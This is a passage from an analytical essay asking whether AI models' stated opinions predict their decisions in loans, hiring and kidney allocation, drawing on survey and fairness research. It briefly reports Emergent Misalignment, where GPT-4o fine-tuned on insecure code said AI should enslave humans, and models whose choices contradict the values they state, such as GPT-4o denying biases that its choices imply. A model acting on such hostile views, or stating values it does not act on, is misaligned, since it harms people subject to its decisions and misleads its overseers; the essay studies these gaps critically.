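These errors measure how well the models predict the public's opinions, not how closely the models share them. When Claude answered that abortion should be legal in some cases, it was guessing what 6,700 other people would say. A model could make these guesses perfectly and still disagree with most of the people it was imitating. The errors do count against using a model as a delegate or a mirror of the public, since both roles require knowing what the public thinks.

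The imitations were also too uniform. In the Pew Research Center's synthetic poll, 47 per cent of the questions had at least one answer that no digital twin chose. Among the real respondents, at least one person chose each answer on every question. On trade between China and the United States, 98 per cent of the twins thought China benefits more, compared with 42 per cent of people. Claude tended to choose moderate answers such as "somewhat", while GPT-5.1 tended to choose extreme ones. The OpinionQA measure would penalise Claude's tendency fairly lightly, because a middle option is never very far from anyone's answer.

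The twins' answers also lagged behind changes in public opinion. Their approval of Trump was 46 per cent in both January and April 2026, while real approval fell from 37 to 34 per cent. Models learn from text that ends at a certain date, so a model that closely matches public opinion can become a poor match as opinion changes. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), Pew's summary of the research, reports that the twins' errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

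Predicting individuals seems even harder. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used choices that 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil had made between pairs of policies. They gave models each person's details, sometimes including where the person stood between left and right, and had the models choose between the same pairs. In the main Chilean comparison, the models chose the same policy as the person they were imitating only 51 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

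On a smaller set of Chilean choices, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared the models with simpler methods. A rule that used only each policy's popularity got 67.9 per cent right, while the models got between 53.0 and 61.4 per cent. Adding people's personal details to that rule raised its accuracy only to 68.7 per cent, so such details may not reveal much about what a person wants.

They also placed everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who made similar choices close together. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the real people's, so a simulated person was typically at most about a third as far from the centre as a real one. The models were open and had up to about 32 billion parameters, and leading commercial models might do better. But the results fit Pew's finding that larger models also lose much of the variety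 in people's views.

A hospital that wants a model to follow its patients' wishes would therefore do better to ask them than to have the model guess. A kidney patient can say whether she would want children to count, and the model can use her answer. Asking is harder when a decision affects millions of people, but surveying a few thousand would still be more reliable than polling their digital twins.

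### Asking the public how models should behave

AI companies have also asked the public for its views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a process in which developers choose a target population, collect principles from its members, train a model on those principles and evaluate the result. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey comparing the public's views with its Model Spec.

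OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a model on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

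On average, participants agreed with GPT-5's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to judge. If it counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree with participants half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from GPT-5's training rather than from OpenAI's rules.

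OpenAI used both a researcher and a reasoning model to turn disagreements into proposals. The researcher realised from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The reasoning model missed this, but it could handle far more responses. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news report, the changes included new guidelines on political content.

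OpenAI kept the final decision. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. This seems sensible, since a person ranking four responses to one request has little reason to think about what would happen if millions of people made the same request. But OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised their own views in them.

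OpenAI also avoided the hardest part of the problem by looking for preferences that survey participants shared and leaving their disagreements with each other for later research. CivAI notes that people disagreed significantly on many important questions in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveys. A company can leave a contested rule out of a document until it has a better way to settle it, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose between them even if the public is evenly split.

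## Whether a model's stated opinions predict its decisions

Even if the hospital settles whose opinions should count and finds a model whose answers match them, it still doesn't know whether the model will choose patients accordingly. The agreement view depends on the model doing so. Researchers can test this by asking a model what it values, giving it cases to decide, and comparing its decisions with its stated values.

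### When a few questions would be enough

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a test, similar to a driving test, that could certify an agent's values with very few questions. They call an agent aligned with a person if, wherever it starts, its choices lead to the best results available by that person's values. An agent is ε-aligned if its results fall short of the best by at most ε.

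A kidney example shows how such a test could work. Suppose patients differ only in how many whole years they have waited and whether they have children, and the hospital treats having children as worth two and a half years of waiting. It asks the model two questions:

1. Would it choose a parent over a childless patient who has waited two years longer? The hospital would.
2. Would it choose the parent if the other patient had waited three years longer? The hospital would not.

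If the model ranks patients by years waited plus a fixed bonus for children, and it gives the hospital's answer both times, its bonus must be between two and three years. It will then agree with the hospital about every possible pair of patients.

The general method is similar. Suppose an agent judges outcomes by adding up their features with weights w. If it prefers outcome B to outcome A, then

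w · (features of B − features of A) > 0.

Each answer rules out some weights. Brown and colleagues proved that, with the right questions, only weights that lead to the person's preferred choices remain.

The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the option it ranks highest by its own weights, and that it uses the same features as the person. The test also depends on the agent using the same weights to answer questions as it does to make decisions. A model that gave extra credit for a politely written letter could pass the kidney test and still choose the wrong patient later.

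Watching what an agent does can't prove that it is exactly aligned, because it might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. In this theory, a questionnaire can therefore prove more than a performance test, but only because the answers are assumed to be true.

Brown and colleagues also tried their method in a driving simulator. When a computer program stood in for the person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72 per cent accurate. A similar test could work for a language model only if the model has consistent preferences and acts on them.

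### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give the best-known evidence that they do. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to balance out any preference for one letter. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of a model preferring x to y was

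Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should prefer the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest did so in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were a coin toss.

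Consistency alone does not show that the preferences affect anything, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60 per cent of the time. Their answers to the two kinds of question were therefore related, though the models were still only saying what they would do.

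GPT-4o's choices implied some disturbing preferences, such as trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had to take a side, but it chose "no preference" every time that answer was available.

Khan and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to choose can create apparent preferences. This seems right about what GPT-4o says when it can answer neutrally. But a model that allocates kidneys has to choose, so its forced answers might predict its decisions better than its neutral ones, though their experiment did not test this.

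Evidence also suggests that training can change a model's statements and actions together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did this about 20 per cent of the time. A survey with one such question would probably miss the problem, but one with ten would catch it about 89 per cent of the time if the answers were independent. So a questionnaire can sometimes reveal that something has gone wrong in training, even if it can't predict particular decisions.

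### Stated values and moral dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' stated values with their choices more directly. They took 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI, and generated 3,000 dilemmas in which a model had to choose between two actions, each supported by different values. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has exaggerated how well a drug works, but reporting this would deprive terminally ill children of the drug. If a model chooses to report the exaggeration, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. They then ranked the 16 values for each model by their wins and losses across all the dilemmas.

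The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, for every pair of values and in five wordings. The resulting rankings bore little resemblance to those from the dilemmas. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when they had to choose an action.

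With only 16 values, a correlation must be beyond about 0.5 in either direction to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers therefore detected no relationship between the values the models stated when asked this way and the choices they made, and the negative correlations aren't evidence that the models act against their stated values.

How well a model's stated opinions predict its decisions depends heavily on how it is asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' answers to abstract questions with their choices in dilemmas, and sometimes let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference". When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. The correlation also rose for many other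 models. This is probably because a model that can say "depends" takes a side only when its preference is fairly strong, and strong preferences are more likely to affect its choices.

When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below. Some models took a side so rarely that there was little to compare. A kidney decision resembles the version in which the model has to choose, but a benefits office that lets a model refer unclear claims to an officer is closer to the version that allows neutrality. The office would learn little from the model's ranking of values about how the model would handle those claims.

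Even the more successful method produced no ranking for some models, because neutral answers made up between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's responses to the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it made the choices of every Claude model they tested less consistent with its stated ranking.

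Choices in dilemmas seem to predict some other behaviour. Chiu and colleagues compared 28 models' rankings of 16 values with their scores on HarmBench, a test of whether people can get models to help with things like cybercrime. Models that put more weight on privacy or truthfulness tended to be safer (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43), while models that put more weight on care tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about one. This is useful evidence, but many of the models came from the same few families, so they are not 28 independent cases.

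Chiu and colleagues also report that when a model's chosen action reflected truthfulness, it was 0.22 times as likely to involve power-seeking as when it did not. This result is less informative about models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risky behaviour in the same actions. An action labelled as truthful is unlikely to be labelled as deceptive too, whichever model chooses it.

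The values did correspond to some differences between models. In one dilemma, an AI that marks creative writing finds what looks like a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which ranked care among their top three values, chose to report it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked care 10th and 11th, did not.

All these choices were still hypothetical. Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which people show by making real choices, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most studies of models have measured only the stated kind. The researchers therefore made 20 leading models carry out whichever tasks they chose. All the models had similar preferences, and among questions they favoured those that asked them to explain concepts or troubleshoot. But having to do a chosen task is a minor consequence compared with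 refusing someone a kidney, so even this design doesn't test how models make such serious decisions.

### Stated values and everyday actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used more ordinary situations. The researchers crossed 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and health, and 56 values to get 7,392 combinations. For each one, a model rated how much it agreed with the value in that setting. In a separate task, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task.

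In one example, a model asked about work in India disagreed with valuing social power. But it then chose to make decisions for its team and ensure everyone kept to its timelines.

The seven models' actions contradicted their stated values in 14 to 19 per cent of combinations. That sounds like a small gap, yet Shen and colleagues describe it as substantial. They rely mainly on a measure called F1, which focuses on the values that a model rejects:

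F1 = 2d / (2d + m).

Here d is the number of combinations in which the model said it disagreed with the value and acted against it, and m is the number in which its answer and action did not match. A model whose answers and actions match perfectly scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at 0.179.

One can work backwards from these figures to see what GPT-4o-mini did. It had 1,144 mismatches, so d must be about 740, and the rest follows:

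| | Chose the action that expressed the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it agreed with the value | about 5,510 | 415 |
| Said it disagreed | 729 | about 740 |

GPT-4o-mini acted in line with its stated view about 93 per cent of the time when it said it agreed with a value, but only about half the time when it said it disagreed. The overall match was 85 per cent, only slightly higher than the roughly 80 per cent that a model would have achieved by ignoring its stated values and always choosing the action that expressed the value.

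Still, GPT-4o-mini's answers helped predict its decisions. We would expect it to act against a value about 16 per cent of the time overall, but about 50 per cent of the time when it had said it disagreed with the value. A hospital could reasonably investigate after such an answer, but the answer would be a poor basis for deciding whether to use the model.

### Wording, format and role

It is hard to predict a model's decisions from its stated opinions partly because its answers can change with the way someone asks. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed this for an online political quiz. Most earlier research had forced models to pick one of the quiz's answers. Models answered differently when nobody forced them, and their answers also depended on the method of forcing and the phrasing of the statements. The answers changed again when the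 models could write freely. The models tested are now old, but the finding explains why later researchers began to vary their questions.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the same 62-statement quiz by citing earlier research in which models leaned the same way on many different political tests. This is a fair reason to think the quiz measures a general tendency in how models answer political tests. But all of those tests are questionnaires, so their agreement isn't evidence about decisions.

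Khan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international surveys. They made changes that should not matter, such as listing the answers in reverse order or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the typical difference between the 15 countries in the surveys.

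They found similar problems in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs with the same content but opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then gave a preference between the two letters. Requiring them to give reasons first changed their ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. The effect was largest for long-term versus short-term thinking (0.77 on the researchers' measure) and smallest for attitudes to hierarchy (0.02).

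When Khan and colleagues told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, the assigned role also produced significant changes on three of the six dimensions. They call such changes trivial, which seems slightly unfair, since a career coach might have good reasons to like a letter that a manager would not. But an employer should not assume that a model acting as a hiring manager will have the same preferences it expressed as a chatbot.

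This instability is a bigger problem for short surveys than for careful ones, because asking the same question in 50 ways and averaging the answers removes much of the noise. But an employer that uses a model will probably write one set of instructions and apply it to every applicant. If those instructions lead the model to favour individualistic letters, the average over 50 other wordings won't help applicants who wrote less individualistic ones.

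Even stable opinions may not tell us much about other opinions. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into groups by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from only some of the dimensions. With very few dimensions, the results were close to chance. This was true of both the models' answers and real people's, so it is a problem for anyone who infers a model's or a person's whole outlook from a few questions.

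Updates can change a model's ratings as well as its survey answers. Neumann and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how harmful claims could be, to help fact-checkers decide which to examine first. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the model's average harm rating for claims about illegal immigration rose by 1.82 points when the prompt did not mention men or women. A fact-checking organisation that had tested the June version would have learned little about which claims the January version would put first.

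### Decisions about people

The most worrying influences on a model's consequential decisions may be ones that the model would never endorse. Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of the Hebrew University collected more than 43,000 simulated decisions by models and compared them with the judgments of about 1,000 people, according to an announcement on GlobeNewswire (2026). The tasks included deciding how much to lend to a small-business owner, whether to trust a babysitter and how much to donate to a charity's founder.

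Both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned. But the models also treated people differently because of their age, religion or gender, even when every other detail was identical. Older people often did better but sometimes did worse. Religion mattered particularly in decisions about money. Some models rewarded a trait that others penalised, so whether an applicant got a loan could depend on which model the bank used. The announcement does not give the size of these effects.

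*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 rated how far it would trust a trip instructor, competence had about twice as much influence as benevolence or integrity. The three traits together explained about 37 per cent of the variation in its ratings, but much less of the variation in people's ratings. In financial decisions, people often held benevolence against someone, whereas the models generally counted it in the person's favour.

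If the bank asked a model whether religion should affect a loan, the model would presumably say no. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's even though its choices imply that it does. A model could therefore score perfectly on a survey of principles and still lend less to members of one religion. The audit described earlier would be more likely to reveal the problem.

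### Reasons and choices in the same case

A model's answers might be more useful if the questions were about the case itself. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four features. For the drugs, these were efficacy, safety, how easily patients could keep taking the drug and how long its effects lasted. Every choice involved a trade-off between features. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning.

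They fitted a formula to each model's choices in 400 problems and used it to predict the choices in 100 new ones:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄.

Each d is how many levels A is ahead of B on a feature, and each b is the weight that the model's past choices imply. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and has no other preferences. If drug A is two levels more effective and drug B is two levels safer, the log-odds of choosing A are 3 − 2 = 1, or a 73 per cent chance. Efficacy is the main reason for the predicted choice.

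The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the new choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the feature a model named as most important in its decision matched the one the formula identified only 61 per cent of the time. The match rate varied widely. It was 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy choices, but only 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software choices, although the formula predicted 87 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices.

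The formula only estimates what influenced a choice, so errors in the estimate may explain some of the mismatches. The stated reasons were also not arbitrary. When the researchers replaced one feature of the drugs with the symmetry of the packaging, the models gave symmetry as the main reason in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni also asked the model to score how decisive each difference between the two options was, without asking it for a decision. They added up the scores in favour of each option and picked the one with the higher total, which matched the fitted formula's predicted choice 77 per cent of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a model's stated priorities can predict its decisions, but the questions named the exact differences between the options. They were much closer to "How much does safety matter between these two drugs?" than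 to "Do you value safety?"

### What this means for a political survey

In these studies, answers seem to have predicted choices best when the questions resembled the choices. Questions about the differences between two drugs predicted choices well, but abstract questions about values did so reasonably well only when the model could decline to take a side. In none of these studies was a model asked how it would vote and then tested on whether the answer predicted whom it hired, lent to or treated. CivAI's questions about elections and the death penalty therefore have no demonstrated connection to its examples of consequential decisions.

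Researchers may not find a strong connection between models' stated opinions and their decisions by comparing today's models. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' political preferences were closely clustered and that larger models' preferences were more alike in general. Dover and Lerman, however, found that models often judged the same person differently. If two models have nearly the same politics and one lends an applicant twice as much as the other, their politics can't explain the difference. The clustering also makes a connection hard to detect, because researchers have few conservative models to compare with the rest.

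Supporters of the agreement view can reply that this doesn't rule out an influence that all the models share. If every model disapproved of gun ownership and marked down loan applicants who mentioned hunting, comparing the models would not reveal the bias. A researcher could train two copies of one model to hold opposite views on guns, then give both the same applications. If the copies made the same decisions, the opinion would be unlikely to matter for those loans.

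The hospital can ask the model a more direct question about the kidney decision and check the answer. Suppose the model's answer is that having children should count for as much as two and a half years of waiting. The hospital could then have it choose between the patients in 200 pairs and work out from its choices how much children actually counted. If the result was four years, the hospital should rely on that figure, because it came from the kind of decision the model will make. The hospital would also know how far to trust the model's next answer about itself.

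## Whether the decision has a right answer to test against

A hospital can find out that its model gives having children the same weight as four years of waiting, but no later event will show whether four years is too much. The performance view depends on scoring a model's decisions as right or wrong, which isn't possible for every decision.

### Three kinds of decision

For some decisions, people agree on the goal and can later observe whether it was met. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, and can see a few years later whether she did.

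For other decisions, people can observe only a proxy, an outcome that stands in for what they care about. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, for example, but its records show only whom the police arrested again.

For a third kind of decision, no outcome can show whether the choice was right. A hospital that gives a kidney to one patient rather than another will eventually learn how long she lived with it, but that won't show whether she should have received it.

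A single decision often has parts of each kind. A committee that allocates kidneys may ask how long a transplant is likely to last, which it can check against records. It may also ask how much the patient's life would improve, for which a questionnaire is a proxy, and how much that improvement should count against another patient's longer wait, which no record can show. The goal also depends on who is deciding. A commercial bank may want only repayment, but when a government lends to create jobs, repayment is just a proxy for that goal.

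### When cost stood in for need

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one that predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. Sicker patients generally cost more, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care.

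As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

Suppose a clinic spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,500 on each condition of a Black patient. It uses an algorithm to predict each patient's annual cost and offers extra help to anyone predicted to cost at least $8,000. A white patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs six. Every prediction could be exactly right, so testing the cost predictions on more patients would reveal no errors. If the algorithm predicted the number of conditions instead, patients of both races would qualify at the same level of illness.

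*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of illness in patients' records. They were still testing performance, but against a measure closer to the goal. Surveying the algorithm's opinions would not have helped, since it had none. But someone had to decide that the goal was to help the sickest patients rather than predict the highest costs.

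Illness may also be a proxy, in this case for benefit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that these programmes assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A patient dying of heart failure may need a great deal of care but gain little from an extra monthly appointment. A health system could measure the benefit by offering the programme to a random half of its borderline patients and comparing the two halves. If it found that less ill patients benefited more, it would still have to choose between helping them and helping the sickest, and it could not settle that by measuring more.

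*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The question is worth asking before building a model, but a developer who doesn't know how spending differs between patients could easily answer yes.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Even people who agree on the outcome can disagree about how a system's mistakes should fall on different groups. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

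Both claims can be true, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. Her argument uses four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.

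They are related by

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose precision is 75 per cent and the miss rate is 25 per cent in two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
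|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 375 | 150 |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 125 | 50 |
| Others rated high risk | 125 | 50 |
| Others rated low risk | 375 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 125 / 500 = 25% | 50 / 800 = 6.25% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. A court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but then something else would have to differ:

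| What the court lets differ | Group A | Group B | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 25% | 6.25% | Precision 75%, miss rate 25% |
| Precision | 75% | 43% | False-positive rate 25%, miss rate 25% |
| Miss rate | 81% | 25% | Precision 75%, false-positive rate 6.25% |

In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap. The records count arrests, so some of the difference in base rates may come from how the police choose whom to arrest.

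Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or it predicts everyone perfectly.

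The reason takes only a little algebra. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, then y must be 1 and x must be 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

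The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing a model with a judge who estimates risks would not remove the conflict. Better prediction does reduce it. With precision of 95 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the false-positive rates in the example would be 5 and 1.25 per cent, and the gap between the groups would fall from almost 19 percentage points to less than 4.

Choosing which rate to equalise is a value judgment. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Equal false-positive rates matter most to someone who would be jailed needlessly, while a possible victim may care more about the miss rate. The choice also depends on what a rating leads to. If the court offers high-risk people help instead of punishing them, the reoffenders whom the tool misses lose out on that help.

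This counts against the claim that measurement alone can show whether a decision is fair, but it gives little support to the agreement view. A court can choose which rate to equalise before it uses a tool and then check the results, whether or not the tool shares the court's opinion about that choice.

### How people choose between kidney patients

When people disagree about who should get a kidney, they disagree about what counts as a good decision. In the kidney scenario of their survey, Keswani and colleagues asked people what kind of AI they would want to make this choice. Other researchers ask people to choose between patients directly.

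Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, described each imaginary patient by eight features:

- number of child dependants
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney
- obesity level
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- hours a week the patient could work afterwards

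In each session, participants chose one patient from each of 60 pairs. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, much as Freedman and Toni did for models choosing between drugs.

The researchers showed six of the pairs twice in every session to see whether people gave the same answer again. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. People changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier, smaller study, also found that people's answers changed.

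Some of these changes may be improvements. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether dependants mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Others wanted more information before they could judge. When a person changes her answer because she has thought about it, the new answer is a better guide to her values than the old one. This isn't true if she changes it because she is tired, and the hospital may not be able to tell which happened from her choices alone.

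### How models choose

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices that people had faced in earlier studies. The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who could differ in age, drinking and number of dependants. Nine pairs differed in only one of these, and five involved trade-offs. Each model went through all the pairs 60 times.

Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients with fewer dependants, whereas GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models tended to choose patients with more when nothing else differed. When age and drinking also varied, those three models' choices differed from most people's.

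The models also gave much less varied answers. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the models compared with them did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. Part of the difference arises because the human answers came from many people, and one person asked 60 times would also vary less than 60 people. But a hospital that used one model for every patient would still get that model's more uniform decisions.

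In another experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally cared more about age than drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. A model could therefore favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people do, and still choose a different patient than people would when the two preferences conflict.

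A third comparison separated easy choices from contested ones. When one patient was better in every respect, typically more than 90 per cent of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In several contested cases, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models tended to give more weight than people did to years of life gained, and less to time spent waiting.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including some newer ones, and ran seven of the 12 both with and without extended reasoning. The two patients were alike except that one had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, which had contributed to the kidney failure. The models could choose either patient or leave the choice to chance.

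In the earlier human study, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient without such a history. Models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4 per cent of the time, and models without it 24.7 per cent. In most of their other answers, the models chose to leave the decision to chance. Yet in a related set of cases, people and models gave almost identical ratings of how responsible patients were for their behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). The models also rated deciding on this basis as more unfair (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people). When reasoning models held a patient highly responsible but still chose chance, they usually acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

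This looks inconsistent with the results of Dickerson and colleagues, whose models rarely flipped a coin when they could. Hosseini and colleagues think the results differ because the cases do. Their two patients differed in only one way, and most of the models would not act on that difference. When patients differ in age or expected benefit, a model can use those differences to choose.

### What agreement with people can show

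Comparisons like these can reveal some mistakes even though no outcome settles who should get the kidney. Almost anyone would say a model was malfunctioning if it chose a patient who had the weaker claim in every relevant respect. The comparisons can also reveal conflicts with a hospital's own values. A hospital that wants parents to have priority, for example, has good reason to avoid a model that tends to choose patients with fewer dependants.

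Agreement with the majority doesn't show that the majority is right. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that patients' past behaviour should affect who gets an organ, so deciding at random may be the better policy. A hospital that retrained its model to match the 67.6 per cent would be choosing to penalise people for smoking or drinking, and it would need to justify that policy with more than a higher agreement score.

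The instability of people's answers also makes high agreement hard to interpret. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a difficult pair 85 per cent of the time. If she answers it twice, the chance that her two answers match is

0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent.

A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 85 per cent of the time, which is more often than her own answers would match each other. If she later changed her mind for a good reason, the same model would be wrong by her new standard, and no one could have told this from its earlier score.

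### Setting the objective beforehand

Supporters of the performance view reasonably reply that an institution can settle the contested question openly before it uses a model, so that the model only has to carry out the decision. For example, people would argue about how much waiting should count, publish the answer, and then test whether the system followed it.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work for a different kidney decision. In the United States, organisations that recover kidneys from dead donors offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, and many deteriorate while the organisations search for someone to accept them. An organisation can save time by offering a kidney out of order, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

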